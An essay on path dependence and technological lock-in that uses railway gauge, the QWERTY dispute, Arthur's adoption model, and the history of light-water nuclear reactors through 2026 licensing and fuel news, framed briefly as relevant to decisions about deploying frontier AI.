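# Whether imperfect early technologies help or hinder safer successors: path dependence and the deployment of AI

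## How an early technology can help or block a safer one

An outcome is path dependent when it depends on the order of earlier events as well as on present conditions. Economists and historians of technology use this idea to explain why some designs stay in use long after the circumstances that favoured them have passed. Path dependence matters for safety because the first workable version of a technology is seldom the safest, and someone has to decide whether to deploy it or wait. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) face that decision at every release.

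People who disagree about such decisions often disagree about how early use affects later technology. Some see the imperfect version as a stepping stone whose use makes a better successor arrive sooner or work better. Engineers and users learn by doing, gaining knowledge that comes only from making or using the technology. The successor inherits part of that knowledge, along with the factories, skills and rules that developed in the meantime. Others expect the early version to become an incumbent, the technology already in wide use, with a lead that keeps a safer successor out. A safer successor here means a later technology that serves the same purpose with less expected harm.

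The two views differ most clearly on what would have happened if nobody had been allowed to use the early technology. If it was a stepping stone, the safer successor would have come later or in a worse form. If it was an obstacle, the successor would have spread sooner, because it would have met no established rival. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the evidence has to come from historical cases and from models, in which researchers can rerun events. Both views can also be right about the same technology, as they are about the width of railway track, the oldest standard example.

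### Three conditions and a railway gauge

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) called a sequence of events path-dependent if events in the distant past, including chance ones, can have an important influence on the outcome. He named three features of a production system that together keep a design in place: technical interrelatedness, economies of scale from using a common system, and investment that is hard to reverse. Douglas Puffert, an economic historian who agrees with David on most points, shows how all three apply to railway gauge, the distance between the rails.

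More than half of the world's railway routes use a gauge of 4 feet 8½ inches. George Stephenson had worked with it on horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle, and he kept it for the Liverpool and Manchester Railway, which opened in 1830 and became the model for many early lines. His rivals for that contract had proposed 5 feet 6 inches. Engineers since then have mostly favoured a broader gauge than Stephenson's.

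Interrelatedness explains why the gauge outlasted the rails and wheels of Stephenson's time. Track and rolling stock wear out at different times, so each replacement has to fit whatever is still in service. The second condition is a case of increasing returns to adoption, meaning that a technology becomes more attractive the more it is adopted. A new line benefits from matching its neighbours' gauge because wagons can then run straight through, and new lines nearly always did match, even where their engineers wanted another width. The third condition takes the form of a switching cost, which is what users must spend or give up to move from one technology to another. Spain's nonstandard gauge became more of a burden as its economy integrated with the European Union's, but the estimated $5 billion cost of conversion deterred the country from switching.

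Where these conditions are strong, they can cause lock-in, in which one technology stays dominant because each user would lose more than they gained by leaving it, even if another would have served everyone better.

The railway history is less bleak than that definition suggests. North America had six gauges in wide use by the 1870s, and its companies settled on one fairly quickly once long-distance traffic made the differences expensive. In India and Australia, large regions had grown up on different gauges before anyone saw the value of a common one, and both countries were still working on the problem a century later. But Puffert observes that wherever railways did convert, they converted to one of the earliest gauges, never to a later and better-considered one. The tramways helped bring about the modern railway, since Stephenson gained his experience on them, but they also passed on a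 gauge that nobody had chosen with locomotives in mind.

### Arthur's payoff table

In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), the economist W. Brian Arthur presents a small model of the mechanism. People replace worn-out machines one after another, and each chooses whichever of two new technologies, A or B, has the higher payoff at that moment. They cannot delay the choice, and they keep what they choose. Nobody owns either technology. Each technology's payoff depends only on how many people have already adopted it, and rises with that number because experience from use leads to more efficient and reliable versions.

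In Arthur's basic case, half of the adopters naturally prefer A and half prefer B. With the numbers he later published, each preference is worth 2 points, and each adoption adds 0.1 points to the value of the technology adopted. The lead changes at random, like the difference between heads and tails in a series of coin tosses, until one technology is more than 20 adoptions ahead. From then on, everyone adopts the leader, including people who naturally prefer the other technology. Chance decides which technology wins, though neither outcome is better for everyone.

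A second example, from the 1989 version of Arthur's paper, ends worse. All adopters now have the same tastes, and B starts lower but improves faster.

| Previous adoptions of the same technology | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of A | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 16 | 19 |
| Payoff of B | 4 | 7 | 10 | 13 | 16 | 22 | 31 |

After n adoptions of its own, technology A gives the next adopter a payoff of 10 + 0.1n, and technology B gives 4 + 0.3n. The first adopter compares 10 with 4 and chooses A. The second compares 10.1 with 4, since B still has no users, and also chooses A. The hundred-and-first compares 20 with 4. Everyone chooses A, although B's payoff would equal A's if each had been adopted 30 times, and would exceed it by a growing margin with further equal adoption.

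How bad this is depends on the size of the market. For 100 adopters, the payoffs total 1,495 if all take A and 1,885 if all take B. The totals are equal with 61 adopters, and with fewer, A is the better choice for the group as well as for each adopter. In a large market, B's first users would have to accept lower payoffs to improve it, and later users would get the benefit. Arthur attributed the failure to the lack of a market between early and late adopters, through which the late ones could pay the early ones to try the less developed option.

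The growth in A's payoff matters little here, because B, at 4, would have found no first user even if A had stayed at 10. The political scientist Scott Page (2006), in *Path Dependence*, argues that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence, and that the real cause is often constraints, because choosing one option leaves less room for another. Arthur's example fits this argument, since each person buys only one machine and B can improve only through use, which it never gets.

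### When experience with A also improves B

In Arthur's table, B gains nothing from the use of A. Real successors usually gain something from transferable learning, which is the part of the experience with one technology that also improves its successor. The amount of transferable learning determines which of the two views of early use is right. Arthur did not propose the following extension of his numbers, which is added here as an illustration.

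Let s be the share of experience with A that also counts for B, between 0 and 1. After n people have adopted A and nobody has adopted B, A pays 10 + 0.1n as before, and B pays 4 + 0.3sn. The next adopter prefers B when

If s > 1/3, then 4 + 0.3sn > 10 + 0.1n is equivalent to n > 60 / (3s − 1).

| Share s of experience that carries over | Adoptions of A before B draws level |
|---|---|
| 1/3 or less | never |
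| 0.4 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 120 |
| 0.75 | 48 |
| 1 | 30 |

The threshold of one third is the ratio between the two rates of improvement, 0.1 for A and 0.3 for B. If A improved by 0.2 with each adoption, s would have to exceed two thirds. So what people learn from an early technology has to help the successor faster than it helps the incumbent. Showing that they learned something useful is not enough, because that is nearly always true.

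The table also shows how easily an observer could misjudge a case in progress. At s = 0.5, after 100 adoptions, A's payoff is 20 and B's is 19. Every user has chosen A and the market looks locked in, yet B is only 20 adoptions away from winning without help. The market would look the same at s = 0.3, but B would never win.

Most safer successors are not yet available when people decide about A, though we have so far assumed that B is, like a rival keyboard in a shop. B may be only a sketch, or nobody may have thought of it, and this affects the decision in several ways.

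The first users of A no longer pass over anything better, because their only alternative is the old equipment. Withholding A deprives them of its advantage over that equipment until B arrives, and it helps B afterwards only if B can attract first users away from the old equipment. Suppose B is worth 4 to its first user. If the old machine is worth 3, B attracts that user at once and its value rises from there. If the old machine is worth 6, B attracts nobody, and a ban on A leaves everyone with the old machine.

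The contest between A and B then starts on the day B arrives, with A already at some number m of adoptions. B needs a run of users who take it at a loss, or whom somebody compensates, before it can match A. That run has a length of

20 + (1/3 − s)m adoptions.

If B arrives before anyone has used A, the run is 20. If B arrives after 100 adoptions of A, the run is 54 (rounded up) when nothing carries over and 4 when half does. Each further adoption of A before B arrives lengthens the run if s, the share that carries over, is below a third, and shortens it if s is above a third.

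The formula leaves out the possibility that A affects when B arrives. Sales of A can pay for the research that produces B, and designers can use the faults found in A to work out what B has to fix. But a profitable A can also draw money and engineers away from the search for B. A full answer for any real technology needs an estimate of this effect as well as of s, and neither is known when someone has to decide.

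### Can foresight and sponsors prevent lock-in?

In Arthur's model, adopters look only at today's payoffs and suppliers do nothing. The economists Liebowitz and Margolis objected mainly to these assumptions in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995). They accept that the past affects later outcomes, and they distinguish three degrees of path dependence. In the first, an early choice has lasting effects, but the path is as good as any other. In the second, people later regret the path, though nobody could have known better when they chose. In the third, people fail to reach a better outcome even though it was feasible and they had the information to see it, a situation Liebowitz and Margolis call "remediable". They consider only the third degree a market failure, and they doubt that anyone has found a real instance.

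Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, return to Arthur's table and suppose that someone owns B. The owner can sell cheaply to early users and charge more later, as companies with new products often do. To match the 10 that A offers, the owner must give the first 20 users of B discounts totaling 63. If the owner then charges each later user the whole of B's advantage over A, the discounts are recovered by the forty-first customer. The owner of A could offer discounts too, but in a large market B creates more value, so its owner can afford larger ones. Liebowitz and Margolis add that even without an owner, adopters who could see the whole table and expected a hundred others to follow would choose B from the start.

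They have a good case here, and it limits the lock-in story, but the case is weaker when B arrives late. If B arrives after 100 adoptions of A and inherits nothing from A, its owner must give discounts totaling about 435 and breaks even only with the 108th customer. An investor would need much more confidence in the size of the future market to fund those discounts.

For years the test case in this dispute was the typewriter. In his 1985 article, David described how Christopher Sholes rearranged the keys of his machine to stop the typebars from clashing. The gunmaker Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and finished the layout, now called QWERTY after the first letters of its top row. At the start of the 1880s the United States had little more than 5,000 of these machines. Rival designs without typebars had no jamming problem, and some used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose home row held ten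 letters that make up over 70 percent of English words. When touch typing arrived in the late 1880s, teachers taught it on Remington's layout. Offices bought machines that trained typists could use, which gave new typists a reason to learn the same layout. By then it was cheaper to alter a machine than to retrain a typist, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of the other designs began to offer QWERTY as well.

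This story includes all three of David's conditions. It also includes a transfer problem, because typists who switch to a different layout can keep their habit of typing with eight fingers but must relearn where the letters are.

The QWERTY story became famous because of the claim that the loss was large. August Dvorak and a colleague patented a rival layout in 1932, and David repeated a finding from US Navy experiments of the 1940s that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days of full-time work. Liebowitz and Margolis re-examined the Navy study, found that Dvorak, then a lieutenant commander, had supervised it, and judged it rigged. Puffert reports that the ergonomic studies they preferred put the Dvorak layout's advantage at 2 to 6 percent at most, while the ergonomics specialist Donald Norman estimated about 10 percent. Kay (2013) goes further in *Lock in, Path Dependence,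 and the Internationalization of QWERTY* and finds that QWERTY and its foreign variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs and the technical problems of their time.

QWERTY, the most famous case, is poor support for the idea that markets get stuck with seriously bad technology. Liebowitz and Margolis had the better argument about the size of its disadvantage. A gain of a few percent would not justify retraining typists, and Puffert grants that their claim about switching "appears to stand". Their account of how QWERTY came to dominate is weaker, because they never dealt with David's point about who taught typing. They argued that makers of other keyboards could have supplied lessons with their machines, but Puffert notes that they gave no evidence that any did so in the years that mattered. If Kay's finding is correct, the layout did not originate by accident, but this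 does not explain why it stayed in use after jamming stopped being a problem.

Sony's Betamax video recorder had a two-year head start but lost to VHS, which Liebowitz and Margolis attribute to VHS's longer playing time. This suggests that a rival can overcome an early lead when buyers can see its advantage before they pay.

In his replies, David mostly avoided arguing about keyboards. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, argues that third-degree path dependence is close to a contradiction. If everyone knew of a change that would leave them better off after all the costs of making it, rational people would have made it already, so hardly anyone could supply the example that critics ask for. He also points out that the cost of switching depends partly on the path taken. Once switching costs more than it gains, staying put may be efficient,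 but somebody could have avoided much of that cost at the start. The obstacles also change over time, since today's users could in principle meet and agree to switch, while nobody at the start could have made an agreement with users who did not yet exist.

David (1999), in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!*, argues that comparing keyboards on a modern computer is the wrong way to measure the loss from an inherited design, because the loss includes everything people spent along the way on working around that design. He also holds that, where there are increasing returns, the burden of proof lies with those who say the market chose well. He is right that economic theory gives them no presumption in their favour under those conditions. But the lack of a presumption is not evidence of a loss, and anyone who wants to hold back a useful technology for fear of lock-in needs such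 evidence.

The reply that matters most for safety is that people adopting a new technology in an untested market usually cannot foresee how good each option will become as more people adopt it, as Puffert observes. The early leader can win just because adopters and suppliers wrongly believe it will stay ahead. David makes the same point about the pioneers. Remington's engineers had no idea that there would be touch-typing manuals, and neither side in the video recorder contest anticipated the importance of rental shops. Arthur (1989) found in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that foresight about other buyers can even make things worse, because rational expectations about what later adopters will choose can strengthen the tendency to lock in.

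Liebowitz and Margolis would class most of this as second-degree path dependence, in which the outcome is regrettable but nobody's failure. That is a reasonable way to judge a market afterwards, but it is less useful to someone deciding beforehand, who may not know which technology will prove safer but does know that the question is open. David advises people in that position to delay irreversible commitments and to fund further research for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would like. He concedes that waiting harms the people who go without. Learning by doing also limits what delay can achieve, because some of the missing knowledge comes only from use. In Robin Cowan's model of technologies of unknown merit, for instance, each trial both improves a technology and reduces the uncertainty about it. The value of a delay therefore depends on reversibility, the extent to which adoption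 can be undone once harm is known, which economists have built into formal models of AI adoption.

Arthur advised acting while the contest between technologies is still close, because a small push can decide it then but does nothing once one side is well ahead. He suggested that a government could pay for the early use of promising but unpopular options, though he warned that exploring many unknown ones is expensive too.

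Foresight may not be enough, as Britain's coal wagons show. British railways carried coal in very small wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, though the economist Thorstein Veblen was already mocking them in 1915. According to estimates by the historian Scott, which Puffert reports, larger wagons under railway ownership would have cut operating costs by about 56 percent and returned about 24 percent a year to society. But the collieries owned many of the wagons, regulations entitled them to compensation, and the railways would have saved little until most of the old stock was gone. The change came only after the state had nationalised both industries. Liebowitz and Margolis cite a study by Van Vleck that found the small wagons well suited to British conditions. Scott's account is more convincing, because Van Vleck's low estimate of the savings came mostly from assuming that the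 ownership and regulation that kept the small wagons in service would not change.

### Harm to people who are not users

The sponsor in Liebowitz and Margolis's argument earns back the early discounts by charging later users for what they gain. But the benefits of safety often go to people other than the user. Suppose B is always worth 1 less than A to the person using it, but spares bystanders a loss of 5 with each use. Society would gain 4 from every switch to B, yet no user has a reason to switch, even with perfect foresight. An owner who discounted B could not earn the money back later, because users would never pay more for B than for A. The bystanders would gladly pay for the switch, but they are scattered, may not know they are at risk, and have no market in which to pay users to give up A.

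Liebowitz and Margolis allow for this. Their 1995 article lists missing markets and affected parties "not yet born" among the reasons people might not take the best path, and in 1998 they wrote that nobody can presume an efficient result where there is no ownership or where one side can coerce the other. Their confidence rests on voluntary exchange, so it weakens as more of the harm falls on people outside the exchange. A tax or liability rule that made users of A pay for the 5 would restore much of that confidence, because B would then be worth more to its users than A and its owner could charge for the difference.

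Chemical pesticides have stayed in use partly because of the harm they do to neighbouring farms. Puffert describes a study by Cowan and Gunby (1996) of the choice between these pesticides and integrated pest management, which relies partly on insects that eat the pests. Spray drifts onto neighbouring land and kills those insects, so a farmer surrounded by sprayed fields often cannot use integrated pest management even if it would otherwise be profitable, and each farm that sprays gives its neighbours a reason to spray too. Where many farms lie close together, it has often been too hard to persuade all of them to stop, and some of the shifts away from spraying happened because pests developed resistance to the chemicals.

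## Light-water reactors and the designs they displaced

Most nuclear power stations are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the fuel and help sustain the chain reaction. At the end of 2024, they made up 351 of the world's 417 operating power reactors, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Power Reactors in the World* (2025). In the best-known explanation of this dominance, *Nuclear Power Reactors*, the economist Robin Cowan (1990) argued that light-water reactors became dominant mainly because the US Navy had developed them for submarines, and that other designs were probably better. Yet the newest light-water reactors can survive failures that would destroy older ones, and they owe much to those earlier reactors. Early light-water reactors may therefore have blocked some safer successors while leading to others.

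### Moderators, coolants and pressure vessels

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms, and each split releases neutrons that can split more atoms. Most reactors slow these neutrons with a material called a moderator, because slow neutrons split uranium more easily. A coolant carries the heat away to make steam for a turbine. Three combinations of moderator and coolant competed for the early civilian market.

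| Type | Moderator | Coolant | Fuel | What holds the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light water | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Enriched uranium | One thick steel vessel |
| Heavy water (Canada's CANDU) | Heavy water | Heavy water | Natural uranium | Hundreds of separate tubes |
| Gas graphite (Britain and France) | Graphite | Carbon dioxide | Natural uranium, later slightly enriched | A large steel vessel, later a concrete one with many steel cables |

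Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. Ordinary, or light, water absorbs some of the neutrons that the chain reaction needs, so light-water fuel has to contain a higher share of the easily split kind of uranium than natural uranium does. Light-water reactors come in two versions. A pressurized-water reactor keeps its water liquid and uses it to boil a second supply, while a boiling-water reactor makes steam in the core.

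The rival gas-cooled graphite designs looked safer in two ways. First, they had a lower power density, so they produced less heat in each cubic metre of core. Fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops, and it can melt if the coolant escapes. In a large graphite core, the temperature rises slowly because the heat is spread out and many tonnes of graphite absorb it, which gives operators more time to act. Second, the gas coolant cannot boil away, as water can.

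The second feature was redundancy. A light-water reactor depends on a single steel vessel, and a large enough crack would drain the water from the core. One tube of a heavy-water reactor can burst while the others hold, and a concrete vessel can lose several of its cables without failing.

These arguments concern particular kinds of failure and do not settle which reactor is safest overall. The Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 had a graphite moderator, a low power density and separate pressure tubes. Its designers combined these features with water cooling in a way that could speed up the chain reaction as the water boiled.

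### From submarines to power stations

The US Navy wanted submarines that could stay under water for weeks, but diesel engines need air. Hyman Rickover, the officer who ran the nuclear programme, chose pressurized water before all the studies of the alternatives were finished. Ordinary water slows neutrons over a short distance, which allows a core compact enough for a submarine. Light water's high power density, which critics later objected to, was an advantage at sea.

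The Navy also tried a rival design, putting a reactor cooled by liquid sodium into a second submarine, the USS *Seawolf*. In Nuclear Engineering International, the nuclear risk researcher John Lindberg writes that the sodium reactor had superior characteristics but was less reliable than pressurized water. That was a sensible reason for a navy to prefer water, but a power station on land does not need to be small and can close for repairs without endangering a crew.

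The Soviet atomic bomb test of 1949 gave the United States a reason to develop nuclear power quickly. In Cowan's account, civilian nuclear power became part of the Cold War competition for prestige and allies, and Rickover's reactor was the closest to ready. When the government shelved a planned reactor for an aircraft carrier, Rickover proposed building one on land instead, partly so the Navy could learn from it for a later carrier. This became the Shippingport power station in Pennsylvania. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran American nuclear research, wanted to do more research first but lost the argument.

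By Cowan's count, engineers were considering about 100 types of reactor in 1955 and about 12 in 1958. They had very little experience of running nuclear power stations to guide their choices, and cost estimates were not much help. In one 1954 survey, the estimated cost of electricity per kilowatt-hour was 6.4 mills (tenths of a cent) from a boiling-water reactor, 6.5 from a fast breeder, 6.8 from a pressurized-water reactor and 10.3 from a sodium-graphite design. According to the survey, even the gap between 6.4 and 10.3 might be within the margin of error.

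Naval contracts gave Westinghouse and General Electric more experience with reactors than any rival had. By the end of 1960, the United States had launched 13 nuclear ships and was building 33 more, and the two companies had built or begun eight power reactors in America and Europe.

Both companies then sold their first large commercial plants cheaply. In 1963 General Electric offered the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey on a turnkey contract, under which the supplier fixes the price in advance and bears any extra cost. The company promised electricity at 4 mills per kilowatt-hour, 60 percent below the figure the Atomic Energy Commission had quoted a year earlier. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016), a history prepared for the US Department of Energy, counts 14 turnkey plants, on which the two companies lost heavily. Within a year and a half of the last turnkey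 contract, utilities ordered another 44 plants without a price guarantee.

General Electric and Westinghouse offered discounts to early buyers, as Liebowitz and Margolis would expect the owner of a promising technology to do, but light-water reactors were already ahead. The makers of gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors would have had to offer even lower prices to compete, despite having less money and less experience.

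Exports extended light water's lead to Europe, where American subsidies applied only to reactor types that had been tested in the United States. France had hoped that Euratom, the European nuclear community, would spread the French gas-graphite design, but European buyers increasingly chose light water. According to Cowan, American utilities took Europe's willingness to give up gas graphite as a sign that light water was good, and European buyers drew the same conclusion from the flood of American orders.

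### A better design that nobody tries again

Cowan models this history as a multi-armed bandit, a problem from probability theory about a slot machine with several arms. Each arm has a different, unknown payout rate, and the player tries to win as much as possible over time. The player can learn about an arm only by using a turn to pull it. In Cowan's version, the arms are technologies, and they also improve with use.

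A small example shows how the better technology can lose, though the numbers are not Cowan's. Suppose 70 percent of plants built to design G work well, against 60 percent for design L. Buyers do not know these rates, so they estimate each one as (good plants + 1) / (total plants + 2) and choose the design with the higher estimate. If the estimates tie, they stay with the design they used last. The first buyer happens to pick G, and the plant turns out badly.

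| What has happened | Estimate for G | Estimate for L | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 1/2 | 1/2 | G |
| The first G plant fails | 1/3 | 1/2 | L |
| The first L plant works | 1/3 | 2/3 | L |
| The second L plant fails | 1/3 | 1/2 | L |
| The third L plant works | 1/3 | 3/5 | L |

G's estimate now stays at one third because nobody builds the plants that could raise it. Buyers will return to G only if L's estimate drops below one third, which happens only if L's failures exceed twice its successes by at least 2. The chance r that L's failures ever exceed twice its successes by 1 satisfies r = 0.4 + 0.6r³, which gives r ≈ 0.46. The chance of ever reaching 2 is r², or about 21 percent. A good design like G produces a bad plant three times in ten, and after one bad plant there is a 79 percent chance that nobody ever builds another G plant.

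Each of these buyers reasonably picked the design with the better record. A more patient player would test G again, but even a patient player who values early payoffs more than later ones will eventually stop experimenting, and may settle on the worse design.

Learning by doing makes the mistake harder to correct. Suppose each L plant raises L's success rate by one percentage point. After ten plants, L succeeds 70 percent of the time, as often as G would on its first attempt, and after that L is the better choice for the next buyer. G would have reached 80 percent after ten plants if it had improved at the same pace.

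Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactor fits G fairly well. The first stations ran so late and so far over budget that British planners turned towards pressurized-water reactors. But Britain had already built enough gas-cooled plants to learn how the design performed, and Cowan notes the irony that from the mid-1980s it did better than other technologies on reliability and availability.

The American market fits the bandit model less well, because utilities ordered reactors without waiting for results, relying on suppliers' promises and each other's orders. In 1968 the largest light-water reactor with at least a year of operation had a capacity of 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to have 926. Gillespie and colleagues report that utilities had ordered 70 gigawatts of new capacity by the time the first full-scale commercial plants started up. The model explains why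 the rivals dropped out better than it explains why light water grew so quickly.

### Was light water the worse design?

Cowan's main evidence was the load factor, the electricity a reactor produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all the time. Up to 1987, light-water reactors averaged 63 percent and heavy-water reactors 73 percent. A comparison of generating costs also favoured Pickering, a heavy-water station in Ontario, over Zion, a light-water station in Illinois. The comparison gave the cost difference as a range because Ontario's management might have kept a light-water plant running more of the time than the world average.

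Differences in management weaken both comparisons. Heavy-water reactors were concentrated in a few places, so their record partly reflects how well Canadians ran power stations. Cowan acknowledges that the load factors don't account for differences in regulation. Light water looks much better if each country counts equally, mostly because of excellent results in Belgium and Sweden, but it still performs worse than heavy water. Cowan concedes that nobody can prove light water was inferior.

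The later record reverses the ranking. The IAEA's figures for 2022 to 2024 also separate output lost to planned work from output lost to breakdowns.

| Reactor type | Load factor, 2022–2024 | Output lost to planned outages | Forced loss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressurized water | 81.0% | 12.3% | 3.3% |
| Boiling water | 91.4% | 5.6% | 1.4% |
| Heavy water | 74.1% | 21.5% | 3.1% |
| Gas cooled | 71.3% | 16.8% | 8.7% |

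Heavy-water reactors have roughly kept their old average, while light-water reactors have overtaken them. Heavy-water plants lose far more output to planned work than pressurized-water plants do, but about as little to breakdowns, so breakdowns do not explain the change. Operators usually have to replace a CANDU's pressure tubes partway through its life, which can take years, and the IAEA still counts the reactor as operational during that time. The tubes made the design attractive on safety grounds, but they are expensive to maintain. The gas-cooled figures come from a small group of ageing British reactors whose good performance in the 1980s did not last.

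These numbers weaken Cowan's claim that light water was inferior, but they also fit the theory behind it. A technology with five-sixths of the world's reactors should improve faster than its rivals, because its operators gain more experience. World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026) reports that average load factors rose most in the 1980s and 1990s, when light water already dominated. Cowan defines the superior technology as the one that would bring the greatest net benefit if it were the survivor. No one can test his claim by that definition, because heavy-water and gas-cooled reactors have never had as much investment or operating experience.

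Gillespie and colleagues offer the simpler explanation that the Atomic Energy Commission tried the alternatives and found light water the most economical and reliable in both its experiments and its demonstration plants. A sodium-graphite plant at Hallam, Nebraska, opened in 1962 and closed in 1964. An organic-cooled plant at Piqua, Ohio, ran from 1963 to 1966. The Fermi fast breeder near Detroit was completed in 1963 but never entered commercial operation because of persistent technical and safety problems. Yankee Rowe, a pressurized-water plant from the same programme, ran for 30 years.

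This is good evidence that light water was the most dependable choice in the early 1960s, but weaker evidence about which design had the most potential, because most of the alternatives got only one or two small plants each, while light water had already benefited from years of naval engineering. Some light-water plants failed as well. Pathfinder, a boiling-water reactor with an added steam superheater, never entered commercial operation, but by then there were enough other light-water plants that one failure did little damage to the type.

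Cowan cites an estimate by the economist Martin Zimmerman that completing the first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12 percent, and completing the second cut it by another 4 percent. But American plants became more expensive as the industry built more of them. Gillespie and colleagues report that plants finished after 1985 cost on average more than three times as much as those finished before. They list inexperienced buyers, larger and more complex designs and new safety rules among the likely causes, but could not separate their effects. Falling construction costs therefore cannot explain why American utilities stayed with light water. Familiar suppliers, fuel, trained staff and an accepted route to a licence are better explanations.

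The case that light-water reactors became locked in is stronger than the case that they were a bad design. Their early lead clearly owed a great deal to the Navy, and later buyers had good reasons to choose them too. We don't know whether another design would have caused less harm if it had received the same development.

### Passive cooling

The light-water industry's own safety improvement is passive cooling. Most older reactors need electric pumps to remove the heat that the fuel gives off after a shutdown, with diesel generators as a backup. In 2011 a tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan disabled the power supply, and three reactor cores melted. A passive design uses gravity, evaporation and the natural rise of warm fluids instead of pumps. In Westinghouse's AP1000, for example, water drains by gravity from tanks above the reactor, and air flowing past the steel containment carries heat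 away. Its designers intended it to stay safe for about three days without electricity or operator action.

The AP1000 took a great deal from older pressurized-water reactors. It uses much the same fuel, and Westinghouse, which supplied some of the turnkey plants, still makes fuel for the older American reactors. Utilities already employed people who knew how to run such a plant. Engineers had decades of measurements of how water and steam behave in a reactor, and had used them to build the computer codes that predict how an accident would unfold. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979 added experience that no test could have supplied, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) responded by requiring changes even at plants already running.

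The share of experience that carries over, as defined in the first section, is close to 1 for a passive light-water reactor and much lower for one cooled by gas or sodium. Light water could therefore help one kind of safer successor while putting others further behind. The two effects do not cancel out. The outcome depends on whether the best available successor resembles the incumbent, and gas-cooled designs have a lower power density, which makes them easier to cool.

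The move from early light-water reactors to safer ones was also slow, and public money helped. Gillespie and colleagues describe how the Department of Energy paid for design work on new General Electric and Westinghouse reactors in the 2000s and backed two AP1000s at Vogtle, Georgia, with $8.3 billion in loan guarantees. The second AP1000 joined the grid in March 2024, 45 years after Three Mile Island. China, which builds its own version, started two more that year.

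The safer design also did not displace the older ones. A reactor is expensive to build but comparatively cheap to run, so owners have good reason to keep an old one going, and the NRC has extended many licences from 40 years to 60. The World Nuclear Association puts the average age of the world's reactors at 33 years as of August 2026, and counts 46 that began operating more than 50 years ago. Owners have retrofitted many older reactors but cannot turn them into passive plants. Most people who live near a reactor will live near an older design for decades after the safer one became available.

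An early accident can also harm every later design. In the 1950s the British nuclear engineer Christopher Hinton told a United Nations conference that the boiler explosion of Richard Trevithick's high-pressure steam engine had set back steam power by many years. Similarly, Lindberg expects that a loss of confidence in light-water reactors would be more likely to end nuclear construction altogether than to send buyers to another design. The accident at Three Mile Island only partly explains the collapse in American reactor orders, which had almost stopped by 1975, four years before the accident, as costs rose and growth in electricity demand slowed.

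### Non-light-water reactors in 2026

The alternatives have survived, mostly where governments supported them. Canada and India kept using heavy-water reactors, and India connected a new 630-megawatt unit in 2024. At the end of that year, 45 heavy-water reactors were operating worldwide, as were two fast breeders and one high-temperature gas-cooled reactor, a newer type cooled by helium. But 56 of the 62 reactors under construction were light-water reactors. World Nuclear Association's *Reactor Database* lists ten construction starts for March to November 2026: eight light-water reactors, one heavy-water reactor in India and one gas-cooled reactor in China.

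On March 4, 2026, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved construction of Natrium, a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor that TerraPower is building in Wyoming. Power Magazine's *A Historic First* describes it as the first commercial non-light-water design to win such approval in more than 40 years. Natrium's sodium stays at low pressure, so a leak would have little force to spread radioactive material.

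In November the NRC issued a permit for four gas-cooled Xe-100 reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, its third construction permit for an advanced reactor that year (NRC, 2026). The fuel is made of small particles, each coated to hold in radioactive products up to very high temperatures. World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that this should allow an emergency planning zone of 400 metres, compared with 10 miles for a conventional light-water plant. The smaller zone would matter to people living near a plant, who bear part of the risk without choosing the reactor.

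Neither plant is close to supplying power. TerraPower expects to finish construction in early 2031, and each project needs a separate operating licence. Dow has not yet decided whether to build and expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027. The new private design that is furthest along is a tiny reactor called Mark-0, from the start-up Antares. It achieved a chain reaction in June 2026, but the test produced no electricity (The Vanguard USA, *Antares signs BWXT TRISO fuel deal for microreactors*, 2026).

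Licensing now looks like a smaller obstacle than it once did. Lindberg argued that regulation had developed alongside light-water reactors and that the NRC's detailed, legalistic approach would be a formidable barrier to other designs. But the technical review of Natrium took less than 18 months, nine months faster than the NRC had estimated, and the review for the Texas plant took 18 months. According to Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process* (2026), the NRC approved Natrium under its existing construction rules, before it had issued final regulations under the 2024 ADVANCE Act, which Congress passed to speed up such reviews.

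Both applicants used a method that the industry had developed and the NRC endorsed in 2020. It starts from the risks of the particular reactor rather than assuming a light-water design. The older rules still add to applicants' work, and TerraPower spent years in discussions with the agency and submitted 14,000 pages. The operating licences will be harder, because the NRC will have to judge finished plants of types it has little recent experience with.

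Fuel is the more serious constraint. Light-water reactors typically use uranium enriched to about 5 percent, while Natrium needs up to 19.75 percent, as New Atlas' *US approves first next-gen nuclear reactor in a decade* reports. Natrium's fuel, high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), is scarce because the existing fleet never needed it. The US government was still allocating limited amounts in July 2026, when World Nuclear News' *Radiant and NASA awarded US HALEU allocations* covered a third round.

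The American company Centrus makes about 900 kilograms of enriched uranium a year in a demonstration plant in Ohio, according to Freedom Bunker's *Reactor Developers Line Up For Uranium Enrichment From Centrus* (2026). Natrium's first core needs about 15 tonnes, nearly 17 years of that output. Centrus plans to start its next set of centrifuges in 2029 and eventually to make 12 tonnes a year, but has not said when it will reach that level. The first cores for one Natrium, one Oklo Aurora, one Xe-100 and one Antares reactor would together take 22.5 tonnes, almost two years of the full planned output.

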